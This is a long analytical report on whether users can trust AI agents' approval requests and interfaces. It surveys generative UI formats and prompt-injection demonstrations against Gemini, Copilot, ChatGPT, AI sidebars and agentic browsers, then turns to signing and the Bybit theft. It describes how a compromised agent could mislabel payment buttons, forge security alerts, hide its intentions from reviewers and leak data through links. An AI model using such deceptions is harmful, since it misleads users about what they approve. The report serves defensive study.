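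They also argue that an attacker who can deceive one model may be able to deceive the model that checks it. Anthropic tries to prevent this by hiding the agent's own explanations and the material it has read from the classifier. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But the latest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode too (an average of 0.09% succeeded), so the test is little evidence of how well the classifier works. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands, and that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless.

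They also argued that the industry had found human approval more reliable, because none of the 21 systems relied on a model alone to judge the user's intent. That argument has not held up well, because within four months Anthropic had made automatic review the default for many of its customers. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People could still decide a few consequential questions while software handles the rest. They rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they engage when the question is about what they want. But fewer requests may not be enough to make them careful. In Yan's study, a second group saw 10 requests instead of 18, because a model had approved the routine actions. They allowed 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly more than the group that saw everything. The session was probably too short for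 a lighter load to make much difference.

An organisation that relies on human approval can check whether its reviewers examine what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends inserting proposals that contain serious errors, and blocking them before they take effect. If reviewers approve those, the agent is in practice unsupervised, whatever the organisation's policy.

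## Who controls which part of the screen when an AI generates the interface?

Even a careful user can judge an approval request only by the words and buttons on the screen, so it matters who put them there. A generated card usually has several authors, and how much each controls depends on how the host turns an agent's output into an interface.

Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* ranks the methods by how much freedom they give the agent. In the "static" approach, the agent picks from components that the host's developers built by hand. In the "declarative" approach, it returns a structured description of a card or form, and the host draws it. In the "open-ended" approach, it generates code such as HTML. Plain text ranks below all three because it gives the agent almost no control over layout. But the agent still has complete control over the wording, so plain text is not the hardest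 method to deceive people with.

Suppose again that a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice for £180.

### Text and Markdown

The simplest host displays whatever the model writes, such as "I'm ready to pay the plumber £180. Please reply 'yes'." The text may include Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate bold type, headings, tables and links. The host converts these marks into formatting and displays the result in the conversation.

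The model writes all the text, and the host renders it. There are no buttons, so the user types an answer, which the model interprets like any other text. The user can click only on links, and whoever writes a Markdown link chooses its visible text separately from its destination, so a link that reads "View your invoice" can lead anywhere.

Markdown only specifies formatting, so it has no rules on isolation, labelling or consent. Text cannot run code or draw a working button, which limits the damage, but the model can still write "Verified by your bank" with a tick beside it, or imitate the host's prompt in a terminal.

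### Components that the host built in advance

A host's developers can instead build a payment card with a fixed heading, spaces for the payee and amount, and a button labelled "Continue to payment". The model outputs the card's name, the payee and the amount. The host looks up the card in its own code, fills in the values and draws it. Clicking the button runs the code the developers connected to it.

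When the developers write the labels and the model supplies only the values, a compromised agent cannot change "Continue to payment" to "View invoice". It can still put a stranger's account number on the card, or show the wrong card. If the developers also built a "Payment complete" card, they can stop the agent from showing it too early by having the host fill it in from its own payment records. A free-text field for the assistant's notes brings back the problems of plain text, but inside a card that the host drew.

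No common standard governs these components, so isolation, labelling and consent depend on each host. Google Cloud says the approach provides consistency and security but limits flexibility. When developers did not foresee a task, the agent has no suitable card for it, which is the main reason to let it assemble its own.

### Descriptions that the host draws: A2UI

Google designed A2UI (Agent to UI) so that an agent can send a description of a card and the host can build the card from a catalogue of approved components. Version 0.9.1 is the production release and version 1.0 is a release candidate, but the project is still labelled an early preview. In the version 1.0 specification, last revised in June 2026, A2UI (2025) defines a basic catalogue of 18 components, including text, images, buttons, text fields and a dialog that appears over the main content. Most hosts are expected to write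 their own catalogues.

The plumber's payment would reach the screen in five steps.

1. The model receives the catalogue and some examples along with the request.
2. It writes a description in JSON, a plain-text format for data. The description lists each component, its text and the message that each button sends.
3. Software checks the description against the format. If it finds an error, it can report the error to the model, which tries again.
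4. The renderer, the part of the host that draws the interface, matches each item to the host's own code and draws the card.
5. When the user clicks, the renderer sends the agent the name of the event, the time, and any details that the description attached to the button. The agent then acts on them.

A button can also run a function in the host, such as opening a web page. In either case, the host draws the button, but the agent writes all the text connected with it. The table compares an honest payment button with a deceptive one, both of which follow the format.

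| Part of the description | Honest button | Deceptive button | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Pay £180 | View invoice | Sighted users |
| Label for screen readers | Pay £180 | View invoice | Blind users |
| Event name | pay_invoice | pay_invoice | The agent |
| Details | £180, plumber's account | £1,800, another account | The agent |
| Account of the click | "Approved payment of £180" | "Approved payment of £1,800" | The agent |

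The last row is new in version 1.0. The agent can write a sentence describing the user's action before the user takes it, and the renderer sends that sentence back with the click. A log that kept only this sentence would record the agent's account of what the user decided.

A button with only an icon needs a label for screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud. Whenever the agent supplies such a label, A2UI requires the renderer to give it to screen readers in place of the visible text. An agent could therefore describe the same button differently to blind and sighted users, and a sighted colleague looking at the screen would not notice.

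The agent can also change the card after it appears. This is useful for showing that a flight has sold out, but the specification doesn't require a card to stay the same while someone is reading it.

A2UI's main protection is that the agent sends the host data to interpret, never code to run. The project calls the result "safe like data, but expressive like code", and Google Cloud goes further, calling the format inherently secure. That claim is fair for the risk that generated code might attack the host, but the agent can still send a false label, because doing so requires no code.

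According to A2UI's *v1.0 Evolution Guide*, the function that opens web pages now works only when the user has just clicked or tapped something, so an agent can't open a page by itself. A click or tap doesn't show that the user understood what the button would do, though, and the specification includes no confirmation step before the agent acts on an event. Hosts can choose to attach a signature or an authorisation token to a click.

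The renderer normally keeps what a user types until the user clicks a button. But version 1.0 also lets a form check an entry by calling a function on the agent's side, for instance to verify an identification number. Such a check would send the entry to the agent before the user clicks the button.

A2UI's written rules on labelling agents have become weaker. Version 0.9 of A2UI (2025), an earlier draft, had fields for the name and icon of the agent behind a card. In systems where one agent coordinates others, the coordinator had to set or check these fields so that a malicious agent could not pose as a trusted service. The production release probably keeps this arrangement, since A2UI's *Evolution Guide v0.9 → v0.9.1* describes only a minor refinement. Version 1.0 removes the display settings that contained the two fields, in order to separate layout from branding, and has no replacement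 rule on identity. A host can label an agent better than the agent can label itself, because the host can take the name from its own records, but version 1.0 does not require it to show a name.

### Web pages in a frame: MCP Apps and ChatGPT

Displaying a web page inside the conversation gives the greatest freedom. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. MCP Apps, an extension proposed on 21 November 2025, lets these servers supply interactive pages as well as tools (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Maintainers from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the proposal with the creators of MCP-UI, an earlier project with the same aim.

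Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* links to a specification dated 26 January 2026 and says that Claude and ChatGPT both display these pages. OpenAI's *Reference* tells developers to start with this standard and treats ChatGPT's own additions as optional.

Suppose the plumber's invoice is stored in an accounting service that has an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* describes how such a page reaches the screen.

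1. The host connects to the server and receives a list of tools. A tool for showing invoices comes with the address of an HTML template, which the host can inspect in advance.
2. The user asks to pay the plumber, and the model calls the tool with the invoice number.
3. The host loads the template in a sandboxed iframe, a page within the page that cannot reach the rest of the application.
4. The host tells the frame about its surroundings, such as the language and the space available, and then passes it the tool's arguments and results.
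5. The code inside the frame draws the invoice and a "Pay" button.
6. When the user clicks, the same code decides what happens. It can ask the host to call another of the server's tools, add a message to the conversation, change what the model knows, or open a link.

In this case the accounting service's developer writes the labels and draws the card, and the model only chooses the tool and its arguments. The user may not realise that the developer made the card, because it appears in the middle of the assistant's reply. Other hosts let the model write the HTML inside the frame, as Google Cloud's open-ended approach allows. The host then has no fixed template to inspect beforehand.

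A server can also reserve a tool for the frame and hide it from the model. Model Context Protocol suggests this for refresh buttons and form submissions, to avoid cluttering the model's context. But if the "Pay" button uses a reserved tool, the assistant can only guess when a user asks what the button does.

The frame cannot read the host's page, cookies or stored data, and communicates with the host only through messages that the host can record. It can connect only to internet domains that the server has declared. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* adds that frames in ChatGPT, called widgets, cannot open the browser's own pop-up messages or read the clipboard. However, a widget may embed another page from the developer's own domain, and the widget's network limits do not apply inside that page. OpenAI asks for a justification and reviews such cases.

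The rules on labelling and consent vary more. The Model Context Protocol overview describes the host passing the frame's tool calls to the server but doesn't mention a confirmation step. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT is designed to ask for explicit confirmation before any operation that changes data through a custom app. OpenAI also requires widgets to show clearly which developer made them.

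When a tool call needs the user's confirmation, ChatGPT does not send the call's arguments to the widget until the user approves. The widget therefore cannot show the real arguments beforehand, and the user has to rely on ChatGPT's own prompt. This division of work is sensible as long as users can tell ChatGPT's prompt from a widget.

### What an isolated frame can still imitate

Isolation protects the host's data from the frame, but it does not protect the user, who can see the frame and type into it. A frame can display a false message that the session has expired and ask for the user's password. The code in the frame can then send the password to its own server through an ordinary tool call, without reading anything from the host or connecting to an undeclared domain. OpenAI warns organisations to treat anything they send to a custom app's server as shared with an outsider.

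MCP Apps also makes the host's style easy to copy. Hosts send each frame their colours, typefaces and border styles, and notify it when the user switches between light and dark mode. The host therefore gives a frame's developer much of what Ye and Smith had to imitate by hand, and keeps it up to date. The reason is harmless, since a chart in the wrong colours looks broken, but sharing these styles also makes untrusted content look like the application around it.

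In Ye and Smith's terms, the frame keeps content and status separate in the computer but lets them overlap on the screen. The frame's edges should help users tell the two apart by position, but Chromium found that people rely more on familiar cues. An accounting service that the user has signed in to can probably display such cues, including its logo and the user's account name.

According to MCP Directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026*, an app can request that its frame be shown with or without a visible border. A host that honours this request lets an untrusted app decide whether users can see where its area begins. In full-screen mode, the frame fills the window, which recreates the browser problem in which a page controls nearly every pixel. An app can also request that its frame float over the conversation while the user continues to chat.

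The host can prevent most of this. The Model Context Protocol lets it decide how its own interface looks, so it can refuse a request for full screen, draw a border whether or not one is requested, and keep a strip of its own interface visible. Because each host makes these choices separately, a user who moves between Claude, ChatGPT and a code editor may see the same frame with three different borders, or with none, which makes it harder to learn a single sign that marks the frame.

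Some proposed uses of frames add to the confusion. Model Context Protocol lists approval workflows among the things a frame can display, and the November 2025 proposal gives a panel for managing permissions as an example. MCP Directory recommends using a frame to show a deployment plan or shopping cart for a person to confirm. These approvals may be fine within the service itself, such as when a manager signs off an expense, but they accustom users to approving things inside frames, where a false approval request would also appear.

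OpenAI's whitepaper lists "misleading widget UIs that could encourage unsafe user actions" among the risks of custom apps, which OpenAI does not vet. Only an organisation's owners or administrators can add such an app, and each user must then link their own account. These measures reduce the number of hostile widgets. To protect users from those that remain, OpenAI relies partly on the developer's name beside the widget. This is much like the company names that Chrome used to display, and removing those barely changed how users behaved.

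A2UI has no foreign code to isolate, but it has the same problem with appearance. Version 1.0 leaves all visual style to the host's theme, which prevents an agent from choosing a brand colour for a fake bank card but also makes every generated card look like part of the host. An agent can combine an approved card, two lines of text and an approved button, and the host will draw something very close to its own approval request.

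### What a valid description can still hide

The format check in A2UI confirms that a description uses components in the catalogue, in permitted combinations and with the right types of data. It does not compare a button's label with its effect. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) studies this gap. Its examples include an "Approve" button whose hidden action is to delete an account, a booking form with an added password field, and a dashboard that displays an internal salary figure where it should show a general statistic. All three pass a format check.

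The researchers found no collection of interface descriptions to study, so they used a program to generate 4,000 of them. The descriptions covered interfaces for booking, shopping, data analysis, forms and workflow approval, and averaged about 20 components each. Of these, 3,000 were harmless. The researchers made the other 1,000, which were malicious, by altering copies of harmless ones.

| Type of attack | Number | What the program changed |
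|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 258 | Put approvals before the required checks, or marked items as approved without review |
| Phishing | 232 | Added fields for passwords or card numbers |
| Data leakage | 228 | Connected a display to private internal data |
| Misleading labels | 207 | Gave a harmful button a harmless label |
| Layout | 75 | Added many layers of containers and filler |

They reduced each description to 18 numbers, such as how many components it had, how deeply they were nested, and how often it used words like "password". One number measured how often a harmless label accompanied a risky action. They then trained three detectors on 3,200 descriptions and tested them on the other 800, of which 200 were malicious.

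| Detector | What it learned from | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Harmless and malicious examples, labelled | 148 | 3 |
| Autoencoder | Harmless examples only | 147 | 39 |
| Isolation forest | All examples, unlabelled | 87 | 28 |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 74% of the attacks, including every layout attack, and was also reliable against phishing. Misleading labels, the attack closest to a false approval request, were the hardest to detect, partly because the score for mismatched labels divides the number of mislabeled buttons by the number of components. One mislabeled button among 20 components therefore scores only 0.05. Uddin and Hajira suggest examining each component separately, which should help.

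The paper discloses the limits of its data. All 4,000 descriptions are synthetic, and none came from a working agent. The detectors were tested on a single split of the data, and not against an attacker who knew how they worked. Because the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the features meant to catch them, performance on real attacks would probably be lower. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how many people the false labels would deceive.

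A quarter of the descriptions in the study were malicious, far more than a real host should expect. If one card in a thousand were malicious, a host that displayed 100,000 cards would show 100 malicious ones. At the rates in the study, the random forest would catch 74 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. The autoencoder would raise about 6,500 false alarms. The random forest's false alarm rate is imprecise because it is based on only three false alarms in 600, but false alarms would still be a problem when malicious cards are rare. A host that passed every alarm to the user would risk teaching users to ignore them.

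Comparing a button's label with its action doesn't work if the agent can give both misleading names. In the study, the harmful action has a revealing name, such as delete_account, but in A2UI the agent also writes the event name. A compromised agent could label a button "View invoice", name the event view_invoice, and send money when the user clicks. The label and event name would match, so a detector that reads only the interface description could not find the fault. The host can find it only when the agent calls a payment tool, because the agent must then state an account and an amount.

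### What each method leaves to the host

The host draws all the text in a Markdown reply and every button on an A2UI card, but the agent can put almost any wording in them. The agent can't draw outside the area the host gives it, so the host can reserve a place for its own messages. It can also keep a component out of the catalogue. Either measure helps only if users can tell the host's parts of the screen from the agent's. In A2UI version 1.0, every card sits inside an outer container that the agent can't modify, which is a natural place for a border or a name.

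| Method | What the agent or outside service can forge | What only the host can draw |
|---|---|---|
| Text and Markdown | Any statement, including a claim that the system has approved something; the words of a link; in a terminal, the host's own prompt | Working buttons and everything outside the reply |
| Components built in advance | The values on a card, unless the host supplies them; the choice of card | The card's layout, fixed wording and buttons |
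| A2UI | Every label, the spoken label, the account of the click, and a copy of an approval request made from approved components | The outer container, and any component that the host leaves out of the catalogue |
| HTML in an isolated frame | Everything inside the frame, including logos, password fields and a copy of the host's approval request | The border, the developer's name and the real approval request, as long as the host keeps an area outside the frame visible |

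## What has gone wrong where AI output and system controls share the screen?

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers got several widely used assistants to display a stranger's words as if they were the assistant's own. These were demonstrations, and the reports describe no real victims. Hundreds of thousands of people have also installed browser extensions that pose as AI assistants. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from companies that sell security products or services. Others can reproduce the flaws these companies describe, but the companies' claims about how users react have much less support.

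### False alerts inside summaries

In 2025 the researcher Marco Figueroa found that a stranger could add a fake security warning to Gemini's summary of an email. The sender hides an instruction in the message as text the recipient can't see. When the recipient asks for a summary, Gemini includes a warning that someone has compromised their Gmail password and gives a phone number to call. Figueroa wrote that the warning "looks as if it came from Google itself", according to Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025). 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in AI systems, rated the social impact as moderate. An attacker could send the email in bulk, but each recipient would still have to ask for a summary and act on the warning.

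Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no sign of real attacks (TechBriefly, 2025). A month earlier, Google (2025) had described one existing defence, a yellow security notice with a "Learn more" link that users see when Gemini detects a planted instruction. Users who have learned that Google posts security notices beside Gemini's replies have some reason to believe a forged one. They may also take the absence of a yellow notice as a good sign, like the people in Jackson and colleagues' study who had read about the phishing filter.

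*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, describes the same weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In its demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a routine business email and got one, followed by an "Action Required" notice that contained a link and warned of a sign-in from an unrecognised device.

Permiso tested three places where people can ask Copilot to summarise an email, using emails that contained a planted instruction. With the Summarize button in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, Copilot refused when the instruction was obvious, but the results varied when the email was longer and more natural. Copilot was usually more cautious in the chat pane beside the message. In Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, it was the most likely to add the stranger's text to its summary. Someone who had seen Copilot refuse in one window would probably not expect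 it to comply in another.

In one test, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put some of their content into the attacker's link. Clicking it would have sent that content to the attacker, even if the user typed nothing on the page that opened.

Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished patching on 11 March. Microsoft had traced part of the problem to how some programs displayed content and handled links. Permiso's account of the fix doesn't mention a label showing which parts of a summary came from the email. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), a record of the flaw, lists an official fix and no known exploitation. It classes the flaw as information disclosure and doesn't mention false alerts.

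OpenAI's response to a similar report was less clear. In Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page and gets a proper summary, followed by a notice that someone has added a new device to their account. The notice contains a working link to a site that the attacker chose, and nothing shows that the notice came from the page. In another version, the notice contains a QR code, which the user scans with a phone, so the computer's browser cannot check the address. ChatGPT also loaded the attacker's images automatically, which revealed the user's IP address and when they had read the summary. Permiso used Firefox for the tests but says the browser was not at fault.

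Permiso reported this on 29 April 2026. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme marked the first report as not reproducible. It marked a fuller version as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an existing report. The duplicate status suggests that OpenAI already knew about the behaviour. Permiso published its findings on 29 May and did not mention a fix. The technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour the same day, according to the software company CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026). Two days later, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) found no apparent fix.

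A stranger's text can also appear some time after the assistant reads it. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers planted an instruction that Google's assistant read when the user asked about upcoming meetings. When the user then thanked the assistant, it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and gave a link, both chosen by the attacker. By then the user had little reason to connect the link with a meeting.

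In all these demonstrations, the host separated the assistant's reply from the rest of the screen, but nothing within the reply separated the assistant's own sentences from those a stranger had written. Phishers who copied Outlook.com's trusted-sender notice had to make the email itself look official. When an assistant summarizes the email, the email can look dull and harmless because the false notice appears in a panel that Google, Microsoft or OpenAI provides.

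### Imitation sidebars and fake assistants

Many browsers now have an AI sidebar, a chat column beside the web page that can read the page and sometimes act on it. In October 2025 SquareX, a company that sells browser security, showed that a malicious extension could draw a copy of the sidebar inside a page. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk*, the extension needs permission to access websites and store data, which many popular extensions also request. A hostile website can also include a fake sidebar, but an extension can show one on any site.

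The copy is convincing partly because most of its answers are real. It passes the user's questions to a genuine language model and changes only certain replies. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* gives three examples:

- A user who asks how to sell cryptocurrency gets a link to a fake login page.
- A user who asks for a file-sharing site gets one that requests access to their Gmail and Google Drive.
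- A user who asks how to install a programming tool gets the correct instructions, except that one command gives the attacker control of the computer.

Asking the sidebar a few test questions would therefore be unlikely to expose it.

The missing boundary is a version of the line of death. A sidebar sits below that line, next to the page, so the browser's interface also begins partway across the window, at an edge users have never had to look for. A page can't draw over the real sidebar, but it can draw a fake one just inside its own edge. Opening the real sidebar would presumably show both side by side, but someone who can already see a sidebar has no reason to open another.

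SquareX told SecurityWeek that it had reported the problem to Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, and to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT Atlas. SquareX says the attack also worked on Brave, Edge and Firefox. SecurityWeek reported no fix and noted that flaws requiring this much cooperation from the victim are hard to eliminate. OpenAI had already stopped the agent in Atlas from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions, but those limits help little here because the user follows false instructions and carries out the harmful step.

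SquareX has a commercial interest in the problem, and its page about the attack offers companies a free audit of their extensions. Perplexity has also previously called a different SquareX report about Comet "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*.

The sidebar attack is a demonstration, but extensions that pose as AI assistants have reached real users. In March 2026 Microsoft described a group of them with about 900,000 reported installations. Its security software found their activity in more than 20,000 organisations. The extensions collected the web addresses users visited and their conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

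A month earlier, the security company LayerX had described another group of extensions, with 260,000 users. According to Kahllon's *AiFrame*, these extensions displayed an interface loaded from the operators' server, so the operators could presumably change what users saw without updating the extension. One of them, "Gemini AI Sidebar", reached about 80,000 users before its removal, while others stayed in Google's Chrome Web Store, according to The Daily Star's *260k users exposed as fake Chrome extensions steal data*. The store itself had featured several of these fake extensions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake AI Assistants in Google Chrome Web Store Steal Passwords*.

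In June, Microsoft (2026) described a browser extension that posed as the AI search service Perplexity. It made itself the browser's default search provider, so everything the user typed into the address bar went to the operator's server, character by character. It then sent the user to a real search engine. Nothing on the screen looked wrong, because the address bar and the results were genuine. But the operator could read the user's input on the way, which breaks the second guarantee of a trusted path, covering what the user sends to the system. Microsoft found no evidence that the extension stole passwords. Google removed it after Microsoft reported it.

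Installation figures show how many people were exposed, which may be very different from how many lost something. These extensions were also simpler than SquareX's attack, since users installed them deliberately, thinking they were useful AI tools. Their success shows that a familiar AI name attracts people, but it is weak evidence that people would mistake a fake sidebar for the browser's own.

### Agents that carry text between sites

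An agentic browser has an AI agent that can open pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published an assessment of several, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It divides the user's surroundings into four trust zones:

- **Chat context:** the conversation, its history and the agent's working state on the user's computer.
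- **Third-party servers:** the computers that run the model, which the user doesn't control.
- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user visits, each with its own private data.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including hostile pages and documents.

Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which normally stops a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent weakens this separation because it uses the user's logins to gather text from many sites into one conversation. Trail of Bits sorts the resulting problems by the direction the data moves.

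| Movement of data | Example from the tests |
|---|---|
| From outside into the chat | A document makes the agent give a false answer |
| From the user's websites into the chat | The agent reads a page that only the logged-in user can see |
| From the chat into the user's websites or browser records | The agent logs the user in to an attacker's account |
| From the chat to the outside | The agent opens an address that contains private information |

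Text planted in a document is enough to make an agent present a stranger's claims as its own. Researchers used this method to make agents say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon and to recommend a fictitious company. They also made the agent hide the planted text, so when the user asked for a summary of the document, it said the document was about butterflies. A user who relied on the agent to check the source would have received a second false answer.

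The attack that logged the user in to someone else's account is harder to notice. The user asks for a summary of a page, and in the background the agent signs the browser in to a site with an account that the attacker controls. If the user then visits the site, the address is correct, the connection is secure and the page is genuine, so they may enter private information without realising that the account isn't theirs.

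The affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and vendors agree on when to publish, so Trail of Bits named no products. Readers can't check whether anyone has fixed the flaws. Vendors' responses to such reports seem to vary widely. Among those whose AI browsers LayerX had tested, OpenAI fixed the reported problem, Anthropic fixed it only partly and Perplexity closed the report without a fix, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*.

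Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the sites and files that had contributed to a conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could contact any site. If it had one entry, the agent could contact only that site, and if it had more, the agent could contact none. The rule would have blocked the login attack, because the hostile page could not have sent the agent to another site. But it wouldn't stop false answers, which need no outgoing request. It also wouldn't stop a demonstrated attack on Instagram, in which a stranger's message made the agent leak private information through Instagram's own chat.

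To counter false answers, Trail of Bits suggests showing users the exact text that the model received, including anything invisible on the original page. It doubts that people would read long documents this way and warns that the display could become "security theater". The approach is more promising for short texts.

### Do people think the system is speaking?

The usual explanation for why these attacks would work is that users trust everything displayed inside the host as they trust the host itself. Andi Ahmeti, who found the Copilot flaw at Permiso, said the most interesting part was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's interface (Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* says that people rarely double-check a built-in assistant. Both claims are plausible, but neither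 company offers data on users.

The closest large experiment is by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*. They gave 303 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person saw one of three kinds of warning and afterwards said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

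| Warning | When it appeared | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder | Beside every reply | 20.0% |
| Alert that stopped work | When the agent's output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

These figures are generous because the researchers also counted people who answered "unsure". Only 2.7% of those who saw the disclaimer could describe the attack correctly. Even when an alert interrupted people at the suspicious moment, three in four reported nothing unusual.

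The evidence for differences between the warnings is weaker than the evidence that few people noticed the attacks overall. The paper describes randomly assigning about 100 people to each warning, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. It also reports that people who trusted the agent less during the task noticed attacks more often (23% against 7%). Distrust may have made them more careful, but noticing an error would also have lowered their trust.

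Some people who missed the attack said the warnings had increased their trust, and one said the alerts had "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues conclude that users can take a warning as a sign of a well-made system. If so, a host's genuine warnings might make false text nearby more believable, but the experiment didn't test this.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study, in which 15 people were asked to set up the security of a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave sound advice for three tasks and harmful advice for the last two. Eight people followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it. Participants were more likely to resist advice that contradicted what they already knew, such as advice to leave the screen unlocked. The study probably exaggerates how readily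 people obey, because participants were told to base their choices on the chatbot's advice and had no internet access to check it.

Interviews suggest the same about people who know little about AI. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), one participant regarded a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact", and others doubted their own judgment when the model behaved strangely.

These studies show that people often accept what an assistant tells them. None of them varied who seemed to have written a message, so they don't show that people think the operating system, Google or Microsoft is speaking. Jagatic and colleagues' phishing experiment did vary the apparent sender, but it used ordinary email.

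No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether people trust a false alert more in an assistant's summary than in an email. Researchers could show the same alert to three groups, one seeing it in the body of an email, one in an assistant's summary and one in the host's own dialog, and record how many people clicked and who they thought had written it. If people trusted the summary about as much as the dialog, hosts would have a strong reason to mark text written by strangers inside the assistant's replies. If they trusted it no more than the email, the attack would be ordinary phishing delivered through the assistant.

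## How can an approval request show what the agent will really do?

An agent's description of an action can be false. If the host shows the user only that description, the user's approval doesn't limit what the agent does next. An approval request needs both trusted rendering and binding to be worth answering. Trusted rendering means that trusted code builds the request from the actual pending action. Binding, the third guarantee of a trusted path, limits the approval to that action. Both ideas are older than AI agents, and people who work on digital signatures have argued about them for more than twenty years.

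### What you see is what you sign

A program makes a digital signature from a file and the signer's secret key. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches. But the signature covers the file's bits, and the signer sees only what the screen displays. The principle "what you see is what you sign" therefore requires the display to match the data that the signature covers.

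In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the statement "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because a signer sees only one of the possible representations of the bits. A contract may look different in another program, or on another day if it contains text that updates itself. One remedy is to let people sign only simple formats such as plain text. Another is a special viewer for signed documents, but it would have to understand every document format, and all of its code would become part of the trusted computing base.

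Payments suit the simpler remedy because a payer mainly needs to know the amount and the payee. In *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), Article 5 ("Dynamic linking") requires a payment's authentication code to be tied to both. It also obliges providers to protect whatever the payer sees while authenticating, so a correct code is not enough if the screen showed false information.

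The rule works less well when a customer pays many people at once. The code then has to cover the total and the specified payees, and someone asked the European Banking Authority how that could work for a batch that might contain thousands of account numbers. Software can easily bind a code to thousands of payees, but few people would read a list that long.

Cryptocurrency owners often use a hardware wallet, a small device that stores the signing key and has its own screen. Malware can change what the owner's computer displays, but the owner can still read the transaction on the device before pressing its button. This helps only if the device can translate the transaction into words. Many transactions run a program on the blockchain, and the instructions to that program are long strings of digits and letters. Approving a transaction without being able to read it is called blind signing.

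### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. North Korea was responsible, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed signatures from at least three people, who signed through a web interface called Safe{Wallet}. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction gave the thieves control of the wallet. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the finding that the attackers got in through a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer.

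The web page showed the signers the transfer they expected. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. He said the address and transaction data on the page had looked correct, and that he had not checked the data on his hardware wallet. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* also said the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device.

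Checking the wallet displays might not have helped Bybit's signers much. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the wallets would probably have displayed for the genuine transfer and for the false one. The two displays differed slightly, but both consisted largely of data that people can't read. The most important difference was a field that contained 1 instead of 0 for the false transfer. A signer who noticed it might still have approved, because Bybit had deliberately signed a transaction with the same setting in January.

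The three signers didn't provide independent checks either, because they all read the same false page. Investigators found the altered code on every machine used to prepare and sign the transaction, The Block reported in *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

The signatures were genuine and covered exactly the transaction that ran, so of the three guarantees of a trusted path, only the display failed. One screen showed the signers false information in a form they could read, and a second showed accurate information that they could not read.

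Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers run a verification program on a separate computer and compare its result with the hardware wallet's, character by character. That is reasonable for a company moving a billion dollars, but nobody would do it for each action of a coding agent. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet that could only make transfers would have produced requests people could read, and this idea would apply better to agents.

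The crypto industry has mostly tried to improve how transactions are translated into readable text. Ledger's *Clear Signing* describes a standard that the hardware wallet maker began in 2023 and handed to the Ethereum Foundation on 12 May 2026. Anyone can submit a readable description of a type of transaction, independent reviewers vouch for it, and each wallet decides whose descriptions to trust, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation launches clear signing standard to end blind signing exploits*. Signers therefore also have to trust the people who write and review these descriptions.

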